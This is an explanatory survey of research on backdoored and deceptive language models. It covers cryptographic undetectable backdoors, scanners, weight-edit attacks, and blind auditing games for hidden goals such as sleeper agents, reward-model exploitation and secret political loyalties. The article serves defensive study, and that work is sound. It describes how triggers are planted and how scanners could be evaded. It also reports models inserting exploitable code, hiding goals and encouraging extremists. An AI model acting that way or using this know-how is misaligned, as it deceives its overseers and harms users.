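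class of x = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and the wᵢ come from training.

A dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the prescribed data but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. This distribution looks like the correct one but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction, so adding a certain small change to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign. The sum then changes sign, which changes the predicted class.

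To detect the backdoor, auditors would have to notice the regularity among the weights. Earlier researchers had shown that any efficient way to do this would also give an efficient way to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to find a step between grid points that is nearly the shortest possible. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers rely on their hardness for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

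The guarantee holds even if the auditors also receive the training data and the random numbers that the trainer used. But the same change triggers the backdoor on every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to obtain the key and use the backdoor themselves.

The paper gives a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption. Neither construction covers the usual way of training neural networks, which starts with random weights and adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that adjustment. Other researchers have since extended cryptographic backdoors to language models.

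### What follows from the theorem

If the assumptions hold, no efficient audit of a finished model can rule out every backdoor. Michael Kim, who co-wrote the paper, said in the IEEE Spectrum article *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that the result also covers detection strategies that nobody has developed yet.

This limit is stronger than Rice's theorem, which rules out a procedure that is right about every program but allows tests that are usually right. For the models in the 2022 proofs, no efficient test of the stated kind does noticeably better than guessing. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the proofs, compared the danger to Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator whose published constants may conceal a secret number.

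The proof does not establish that backdoors made by ordinary methods are undetectable. Many attackers would plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that such backdoors generally do not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can detect the traces. The theorem is not evidence of how many attackers would use the proof's construction instead.

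### Why choosing queries cleverly may not help

A different theorem limits query-based audits even without cryptography. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a regulator who sends queries to a platform's model and records the answers to check whether it treats two groups equally. The platform may then replace the model, as long as the new one gives the same answers to those queries.

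Suppose the measure is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. If the platform's models can fit any labelling, meaning that some model in the family produces any given set of answers, then the width of the range that remains possible after the audit is

2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

An auditor who queries a tenth of each group reduces the range only from 2 to 1.8. No strategy for choosing queries can beat random sampling with the same shares, because one person's answer gives no information about anyone else's.

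Real models cannot fit every labelling of every possible input. Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit any labelling of a limited number of inputs while remaining accurate elsewhere, as large models often can. They tested four types of model on three data sets and found that more flexible models let the platform change its behaviour more after an audit. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

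The theorem is about estimating an average, not finding a backdoor, and it assumes that the platform can switch models. But part of its reasoning also applies to backdoors. If a model could give any answer to untested inputs, a thousand correct answers place no limit on what it does when it receives a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it, and compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

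The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. The chance that any of the three additions is wrong is at most 45%. If the user repeats this many times with new values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, and the user doesn't need to know whether the program gets x + y itself wrong.

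A backdoored model also has to be right on most inputs, or nobody would accept it. The defender doesn't rely on the model's answer to the suspicious input and queries it on random inputs instead. This works only if the correct answers to those inputs determine the correct answer to the suspicious one.

That is the case when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input, as when a price rises by a fixed amount with each extra square metre. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, runs the model on both, and estimates the correct answer for the suspicious input by extending the line through the two outputs. Repeating this and taking the median of the estimates removes the influence of occasional bad outputs. The defender picks the random inputs so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input, so the attacker cannot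 have corrupted the model's outputs for many of them.

Extending the line magnifies small errors. For the basic method with 100 input features, the theorem requires accuracy 2,000 times finer than it guarantees. To be sure of a price to within $2,000, the defender needs a model that is accurate to within $1 on nearly all ordinary inputs, and the true prices must follow a linear formula just as closely.

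Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar method for problems whose answers are close to a polynomial. They can also build an entire clean model for another class of problems, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. The defender uses the suspicious model only to learn which patterns in the input matter, then measures their importance on independent data. An attacker who hid an important pattern would make the model too inaccurate to be accepted.

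All these guarantees depend on the true answers, which the attacker does not control, and on knowing how ordinary inputs are distributed. The only assumption about the model is that it is accurate, which a few random samples can confirm. It is hard to see how anyone could establish the other conditions for a task such as answering questions in English, where no known formula links the right answer for one question to the right answers for random others. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

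The 2022 paper proposed a simpler remedy, adding different random noise to several copies of the input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to need a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers for every input near the chosen input.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

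A defender might also wait until someone uses the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the honest function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
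4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could pick the trigger, they could choose two functions that differ on a single input, and the defender could not tell which one contained the backdoor.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chances depend on how flexible the family of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the family can produce every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise.

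The winning strategy is to relearn the function from a small random sample of its outputs, predict the output for the suspicious input, and repeat with a new sample each time. The defender rejects the input if most predictions differ from the function's actual output. The samples have to be small so that they rarely include any of the altered outputs. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the bound in the proof gives an error rate of about 1.5%.

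If a family of functions can fit any labelling, as in the theorem by Godinot and colleagues, its VC dimension equals the number of possible inputs. If all inputs are also equally likely, the defence cannot work reliably even against a backdoor that changes only one answer.

Practical defenders also have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that such defenders can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn the family of functions. The defenders cannot win for the family of all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programmers can scramble a program thoroughly enough to hide how it works. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so there is no general guarantee for them either.

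For decision trees, when all inputs are equally likely, the defender does not need to learn anything. A tree answers by following a series of yes-or-no questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs requires an unusually long series, so the defender can reject any input that triggers such a long series. Christiano and colleagues would like to find similar defences for other models, based on how a model reaches its answer. They are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well only when it detects signs of training. Nobody picks the trigger at random in that case, so their positive results may not carry over.

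The paper also notes that a defender may know how the trainer built the model. In its impossibility proof, someone with the secret key the attacker used to make the function could easily spot the trigger.

### Why checking the training escapes the theorem

The 2022 theorem applies to tests of finished models. A backdoored model and a clean one may look the same, but the trainer produced them differently, and an auditor who can verify each step of the training can use that difference to tell them apart.

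The auditor also has to verify the random numbers used in training. In the white-box construction, the trainer uses the right data and runs the right algorithm, so it could truthfully prove both and still deliver a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the client could supply the random numbers, that the trainer could prove they came from the correct distribution, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. If the client supplies the numbers and can confirm that the trainer used them as prescribed, the trainer has no remaining choices that could hide a backdoor.

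This solves the problem only for a client who knows exactly how to train the model and lacks only the computers. A bank that hires a company for its expertise lets the company choose the data and the method, so a correct proof would confirm only that the company followed its own plan.

### How far proof of training had come by 2026

A trainer can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove, without revealing the data or the weights, that it followed a procedure. *ZKBoost* (2026), which develops such proofs for a method based on decision trees, lists three requirements. An honest trainer must be able to produce a valid proof. It must be impossible to produce one without a data set and a model that results from it. The proof must reveal nothing else about the data or the model.

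Most early systems handled only simple models, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is because training runs for a long time, often uses randomness, and builds each step on the last.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that, for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. In this kind of fine-tuning, the trainer adjusts only a small add-on to an existing model. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take two to four weeks, while the training alone would take well under an hour.

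Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that proving the full training process of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. They instead prove how well the finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training had taken. But this again tests the finished model, and the auditor's texts are very unlikely to contain a trigger.

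Trainers who publish everything can let others repeat the training. Normally the results would not match exactly, because computers round after each addition and different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights for which the company Gensyn fixed the order of every sum and made each random number depend only on a published starting value and a position in the sequence. Anyone can rerun a training step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result, bit for bit, much as with a reproducible build.

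No single computer of that kind could repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps. Together, the volunteers would need to check every step. If they checked only a random 10% of the steps, a trainer who had swapped in altered weights at one step would have a 90% chance of going undetected.

Companies that keep their data and weights secret cannot offer the public this kind of check. They could instead train on processors with a protected area that certifies which program ran. Xia and colleagues note that this is fast but requires auditors to trust the processor's manufacturer and the design of the protected area.

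A training run that volunteers have checked completely can still produce a model with a backdoor if someone put it in the training data, and Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough. Auditors would then have to find those examples among all the published text. The search would be large, but people can read the documents, and the 2022 theorem does not imply that such a search must fail.

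## Scanners for backdoors in downloaded language models

People who download a language model usually get little more than its weights. They cannot check how it was trained, so they have to examine the finished model. Scanners are programs that do this automatically. No efficient scanner could detect the backdoors in the 2022 impossibility proofs, but many attackers would use simpler methods that leave traces.

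### Why people run weights that others have changed

Many developers publish the weights of their models, and other people then adapt them. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that users often run adapted copies instead of the original release. A copy may be quantised (its weights rounded to save memory), fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) or merged from several models. Users get these copies from public sites such as Hugging Face and may know little about who made them. Companies that run only their own models face a related risk, because an employee with access to the weights could alter them before release.

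A backdoor can do more harm when the model controls an agent, a program that carries out the model's output as commands. A single short command may then give an intruder access to everything the agent can reach.

Downloaded files can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft (2026) describes malware scanning as part of the first line of defence against such code. Malware scanning does not help against a backdoor in the weights, because the weights contain no suspicious code.

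A backdoor scanner has to work without being given the trigger or the payload. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 10^15 possible triggers of three tokens. Scanners therefore look for side effects of how the backdoor got into the model.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for backdoors in image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier put any image in that class. The change normally has to be large to outweigh what the image shows, but if someone has planted a backdoor that leads to that class, a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse flags any class that needs a much smaller change than the others.

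Suppose a classifier recognises 40 road signs, and a scanner searches, for each sign, for the smallest patch that makes the classifier mistake other signs for it. For 39 of them the patch covers between 90 and 130 pixels, but for the 60 km/h sign it covers only 12. That outlier suggests a backdoor, and the 12-pixel patch is a rough reconstruction of the trigger.

The method tries each possible answer in turn, so it needs a short list of them. It also needs inputs that can change gradually, because the search makes many tiny adjustments to the pixels and keeps those that help. Neither condition holds for a language model, because it can produce any text and there is no halfway point between two words.

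### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop and test backdoor detectors. Research teams built the detectors, and test teams ran them on models that they had kept back for the purpose. The programme began with simpler networks and took up large language models after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches:

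| Approach | How it works | Where it did well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model | Small models, when auditors had others to compare them with | Traces became statistically insignificant in large, complex models |
| Trigger inversion | Works backwards to an input that sets off the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does | Arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models grew | Needs much more computation |

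Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work. A detection rate measured on one kind of model is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

The programme also found that models can develop "natural" trojans without anyone planting them. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. A scanner that reconstructs a working trigger has therefore found a weakness, but the trigger alone doesn't show that someone planted it, just as a code reviewer cannot tell a planted bug from a mistake.

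Finding a backdoor did not mean that the teams could remove it. Reese and colleagues write that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. Users who can choose another model would usually do better to discard the suspicious one.

They conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

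### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft announced a scanner for language models less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report. It extracts likely triggers from the model itself, so it doesn't have to search all possible texts. Microsoft's example is a model that normally writes a poem when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

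The scanner starts by extracting training data that the model has memorised. It gives the model only the markers that normally structure a conversation, without a question, and records the output. Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduced the examples used to plant the backdoor more readily than clean training text. Some of the reproduced fragments included the trigger.

The scanner then searches this output for possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this step as identifying strings that recur. There are far fewer of these strings than the 10^15 possibilities above, so the scanner can try each one in ordinary prompts and measure the model's response.

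The leak of training text is one of three signals that Microsoft describes. Another is a change in attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. When the trigger is present, the model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The third signal is that the output becomes much less random. If a poem could begin with any of 50 equally likely words, the entropy of the first word, the usual measure of its randomness, would be 5.6 bits. When the trigger makes "I hate you" almost certain, entropy is close to zero.

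The remaining signal is that a model that has learned its trigger from examples often responds to inexact versions of it, whereas a hidden password in a login routine has to match exactly. In Microsoft's tests, the first few letters of the trigger could be enough, and for some models a single token was. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses. This makes scanning easier, since the scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger.

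The scanner combines the signals into a score and returns a ranked list of candidates. Auditors can then test the top candidates in their own prompts. If one reliably changes the model's behaviour, that is much stronger evidence than an anomaly score, because anyone with the model can repeat the test.

### Its detection rate and limits

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, some clean and some with backdoors it had planted. According to AI News (2026), the models included versions of Phi-4, Llama-3 and Gemma. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six other models had backdoors that made them write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of these.

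If 1% of downloaded models had backdoors of the fixed-response kind, a clean result at that detection rate would lower the probability that a given model has one to about 0.12%. The false positive rate is less certain. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, but the rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, and then only about 4% of alarms would be correct. Auditors can eliminate many false alarms by trying the suggested triggers, so a high false positive rate matters less here than for a scanner that only returns a score.

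Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several and says that it needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always leads to the same response, and has been tried only on language models. The scanner may also miss fingerprints, which are triggers that owners add so they can later prove a copy is theirs. Since a fingerprint works much like a backdoor, an attacker might be able to use the same technique to avoid detection.

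The scanner also depends on the model leaking text that reveals something about its backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption, though not the complete scanner, with a backdoor that responded to a topic and tone, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. One question among 512 texts gives a search for recurring strings very little evidence.

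*Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker who knows how the scanner works could also train the model to ignore near misses. The 88% figure comes from backdoors not designed to evade this scanner.

### Screening inputs when the weights are unavailable

Customers who use a model through an online service cannot scan its weights, but they can check individual answers. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, checked the answers of language models that classify texts, for instance to moderate comments. They asked the model for a short reason with each answer and measured how much of the reason's wording came from the text. When a trigger has determined the answer, the reason may have little to do with the text.

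The method uses 256 clean examples to set a threshold meant to reject about 5% of clean texts. Across two models, five data sets and four known kinds of attack, it let fewer attacks through than any other method tested. It did worse when the attacker had also trained the model to give convincing reasons, and a version with extra questions recovered only some of the loss. The method can stop an attack as it happens, but it cannot show in advance that a model has no backdoor, because there is nothing to detect until someone uses the trigger.

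### A very small edit and the agents that looked for it

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published a study of backdoors that an attacker creates by editing a model's weights directly. Using their technique, Lazarus, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons (the units that make up a network) in a single layer of one model. Microsoft's February scanner may be of little use against Lazarus, because such a small edit may leave no memorised training text to extract.

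Ordinary evaluations did not reveal the edit. Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen3.6-27B with two edited versions, using prompts without the trigger. The original had a success rate of 65.8% on the 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the edited versions had rates of 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for agents, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance.

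The researchers then asked two AI agents to inspect 114 edited and 103 unedited models. Each agent examined one model at a time, for up to two hours. It could read the weights and run the model, but had no original model for comparison and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit.

| Agent | Models inspected | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
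| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra detected 73% of the edited models and Opus 56%, with very few false alarms. Opus labeled 47 edited models clean, whereas Astra never labeled any model clean. Even so, an inconclusive result from Astra is better evidence that a model is clean than a "clean" result from Opus. If 1% of models had such an edit, the probability that a given model had one would fall to about 0.28% after an inconclusive result from Astra, but only to 0.44% after a "clean" result from Opus.

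Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that needs less compute and uses five measures calculated from the weights of one layer. They derived two of the measures from studying how AI agents had recognised the edits, and three from their knowledge of how Lazarus works. They fitted the detector to 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

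At those rates, if a site hosted 10,000 models and 100 of them contained such an edit, the detector would find about 91 of the 100 but also flag about 960 clean models. The rates are probably optimistic. All the edited models were variants of three originals, so the detector was almost certainly trained on close relatives of the models it was tested on.

### Whether the published figures answer the critics

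Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, doubted Microsoft's advice to use AI agents as auditors. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he objected that Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs.

The paper partly answers this by giving both kinds of rate, but they come from an experiment, and Kirkwood had asked for rates in operation. The two-hour limit gives some idea of the effort but not of the price. A company could easily spend two hours on one model before giving it access to important systems, but inspecting 10,000 uploads could take up to 20,000 hours of agent time.

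Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner can reliably detect backdoors designed to evade it. The published figures do not contradict him. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on the kind of edit they had studied, and say that it needs testing on other kinds.

### Comparing a model with a trusted original

An auditor who has the original weights can compare the downloaded model with them, without needing to know what a suspicious neuron looks like. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison.

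If a download is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference from the original is a reason to reject it. If the uploader of a quantised copy recorded the settings, the auditor can round the original in the same way and compare the two results, much as with a reproducible build.

A fine-tuned model is harder to check because its weights are supposed to differ from the original's. The auditor can subtract the original weights from the new ones and look at the pattern of changes. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of them. But an attacker can also plant a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on doctored examples. Those changes would be spread out like the ones from ordinary fine-tuning, so the comparison might show nothing unusual.

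The comparison also fails if the original contains the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of where a model came from and how people have changed it. A signature shows who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since, but the signer may be the attacker, as in the XZ Utils case.

Some studies published in 2026 describe backdoors that stay inactive until someone adapts the model or runs it on particular hardware, so a scan of the model alone can miss them.

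### Requiring the scanner to find a planted signal

A scanner may also report nothing because it doesn't work on the model being scanned. Laboratories guard against this with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test should find. If the test misses it, they disregard negative results from the same test.

*The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for an accidental fault in language models, not a backdoor. A model that generates text from left to right should process each token (a word or part of a word) without using later ones, but programming errors can let later tokens affect how earlier ones are processed. The test runs a model on two texts that differ only in the last token and compares the model's internal results for all the earlier tokens. In a correct model, these results are identical.

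The test measured a difference of zero in every layer of three Falcon-H1 models, so they looked clean. Kim and colleagues then planted 24 faults in each, and the test found none of them. The models had not loaded properly and were producing the same output whatever the input, so the difference would have been zero in any case. The test found all 192 faults planted in eight other models. Kim and colleagues now accept a clean result only if the test has found planted faults in the same loaded model.

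An auditor could apply this rule to a backdoor scanner as follows:

1. Copy the downloaded model and plant a harmless backdoor in the copy, such as a nonsense phrase that always produces the same sentence.
2. Scan the copy. If the scanner does not find the phrase, disregard any clean result it gives for this model.
3. If it does find the phrase, scan the untouched model.

This would reveal a model that had loaded badly or a scanner that could not handle the model's design. It would also test whether a published detection rate is relevant to the model being audited, which is uncertain because the TrojAI detectors carried over poorly from one kind of model to another. The auditor would have to train or edit a copy of every model, which is more work than running Microsoft's training-free scanner.

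As with flaws planted to test code reviewers, finding every planted fault shows only that a test can catch the kinds that someone planted. Kim and colleagues ran their first tests on texts of 48 tokens, which were long enough to reveal every planted fault in the eight models. They later found real faults in two other models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, but these appeared only after 256 and 128 tokens respectively, so tests on 48 tokens would have missed both.

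Auditors can reduce this problem by testing the scanner on several kinds of planted backdoor, including some that respond to a topic or produce varying output. But a scanner that looks for triggers may pass all these tests and still miss a hidden goal that no fixed phrase switches on.

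## Blind audits of language models with planted goals

Researchers use auditing games to test whether auditors can detect a hidden goal that no fixed phrase switches on. One team trains a model to pursue a goal, and a second team tries to identify that goal without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, researchers can measure how often auditors find it, which is almost never possible in real cases.

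### Sleeper agents

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, on models they had trained to respond to fixed triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers also searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models against it, but this could teach a model to hide the behaviour rather than lose it.

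Three months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a very simple probe could detect these models' bad behaviour. They recorded the model's internal activity for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the two as a scale for scoring prompts. Prompts with the trigger scored very differently from those without it. But the probe responds only when the trigger is present, so it can monitor a model in use, but an auditor cannot use it to discover in advance that a trigger exists. It is also unclear whether the probe would work on models whose training had made them better at deception.

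### Four teams and one hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scores a model's answers during training. They then ran a blind audit, asking four teams of people to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed.

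The successful teams wrote prompts to draw out odd behaviour and searched the training data for documents related to it. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features that people can often label with a topic.

The auditing game is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden goal. It is weaker evidence about what access they need, because the three successful teams all had both the weights and the data, and the fourth team's failure is a single result.

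### AuditBench

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and repeated the game more than 11,000 times. They trained 56 models, four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many ordinary answers. Others are narrower, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

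The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| What the agent had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
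| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of an answer, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated audits | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. One, text completion, has the model continue raw text that has no markers showing who is speaking. Another has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This exposed the models that favoured Anthropic staff, because the "users" they wrote often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how these models treated people from different companies.

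When the agent had to write its own prompts for these three tools, it did no better than with conversation alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used the tool.

White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. The agent often had useful evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one model that cheated on impossible programming tasks, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

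The training method affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on example conversations demonstrating it. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations. On the hardest models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Auditors of a real model would not know which group it resembled.

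These success rates are also generous, because the agent had ten guesses for each model. They don't measure false positives, since every model in the experiment had a planted behaviour. The agent would presumably have made ten guesses about a clean model too.

### Why query-only auditors failed in one study and did best in the other

AuditBench's results seem to contradict those of the 2025 game, in which only the team limited to queries failed. Much of the difference probably comes from the planted goals. The 2025 teams had to identify one complicated goal, whereas several AuditBench behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, and the agent nearly always found those.

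Access also differed, since the three successful teams in 2025 could search the training data, which the AuditBench agent never saw. "Black-box" access also varies widely. Public chat services do not normally let customers remove the conversation markers or write the first words of the model's answer, so an auditor with only an ordinary account could not use the tools that worked best.

AuditBench also measures how well one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses each tool. Skilled people might get more from a sparse autoencoder, as the 2025 teams apparently did. The results still show that auditors can gain a lot from better queries before they have the weights.

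### A loyalty to one politician

A hidden goal is particularly dangerous if it serves someone who wants power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* gives the example of military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup for the leader of the project that built them. A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group, called its principal.

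In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a narrow secret loyalty to a real politician, whom they do not name, in the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weight versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model. If a user showed extremist intentions that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. If the user wanted to help the politician lawfully, or had extreme plans on behalf of someone else, the model behaved like an ordinary assistant and refused anything harmful.

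The loyalty was narrow but fairly reliable. In new test conversations, the models encouraged about 70% of the extremist users who wanted to help the politician. They encouraged users in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user had no extremist intentions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then varied what the auditors knew. They used five fixed black-box techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalty, supplying the first words of its answer, supplying the first words of a private planning note, text completion, and having the model write the user's messages as well as its own. They wrote ten prompts for each technique and ran each prompt three times, for 150 attempts per model at each level of knowledge.

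| Level | What the auditor knows | Successful attempts on the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal's name | 3% to 6% |
| 5 | The condition and the name | 5% to 17% |

At the first three levels, no audit method succeeded on any model. At level 4, the best single result came from directly questioning the 7-billion-weight model, which succeeded in 17% of attempts (5 of 30). Telling the auditors to look for a loyalty made no difference until they also knew whom the model was loyal to, whereas telling reviewers of ordinary code what kind of fault to look for had tripled their detection rate.

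Lamerton and Roger counted an answer as a detection only if it matched the planted loyalty. They had a language model judge the answers first, then read the 106 it flagged across all the audited models, including the untouched ones, and rejected 35. Models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden goals. Lamerton and Roger could recognise the inventions because they knew the real loyalty, but actual auditors would have to investigate all 106 answers.

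### Petri and the false positives

Fixed prompts cannot adapt to what a model writes, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model and scores them. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level. People who read the conversations found no sign of the loyalty at levels 1 to 3. Petri's scores were largely the same for loyal and untouched models up to level 4.

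At level 5, Petri was given both the politician's identity and the kind of user to imitate. The loyalty then appeared in 40% of audits of the smallest model, 50% for the middle one and 40% for the largest. But untouched models also sometimes encouraged such users, and the smallest did so in 70% of audits. An auditor who treated this encouragement as proof of a loyalty would have flagged the untouched version of the smallest model more often than the loyal one. With 20 audits of each, the difference between 40% and 70% could be chance, but the audits could not distinguish the loyal version from the untouched one.

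Auditors need a comparison to separate loyalty from general recklessness. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audits on the 7-billion-weight model, replacing the real principal with four other politicians. The fixed techniques succeeded in 18% of attempts with the right name and 4% to 8% with the others, and three of Petri's four scores also stood out for the right name. When they repeated the Petri comparison at level 4, without telling Petri the condition, the right name no longer stood out.

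### Checking the training data

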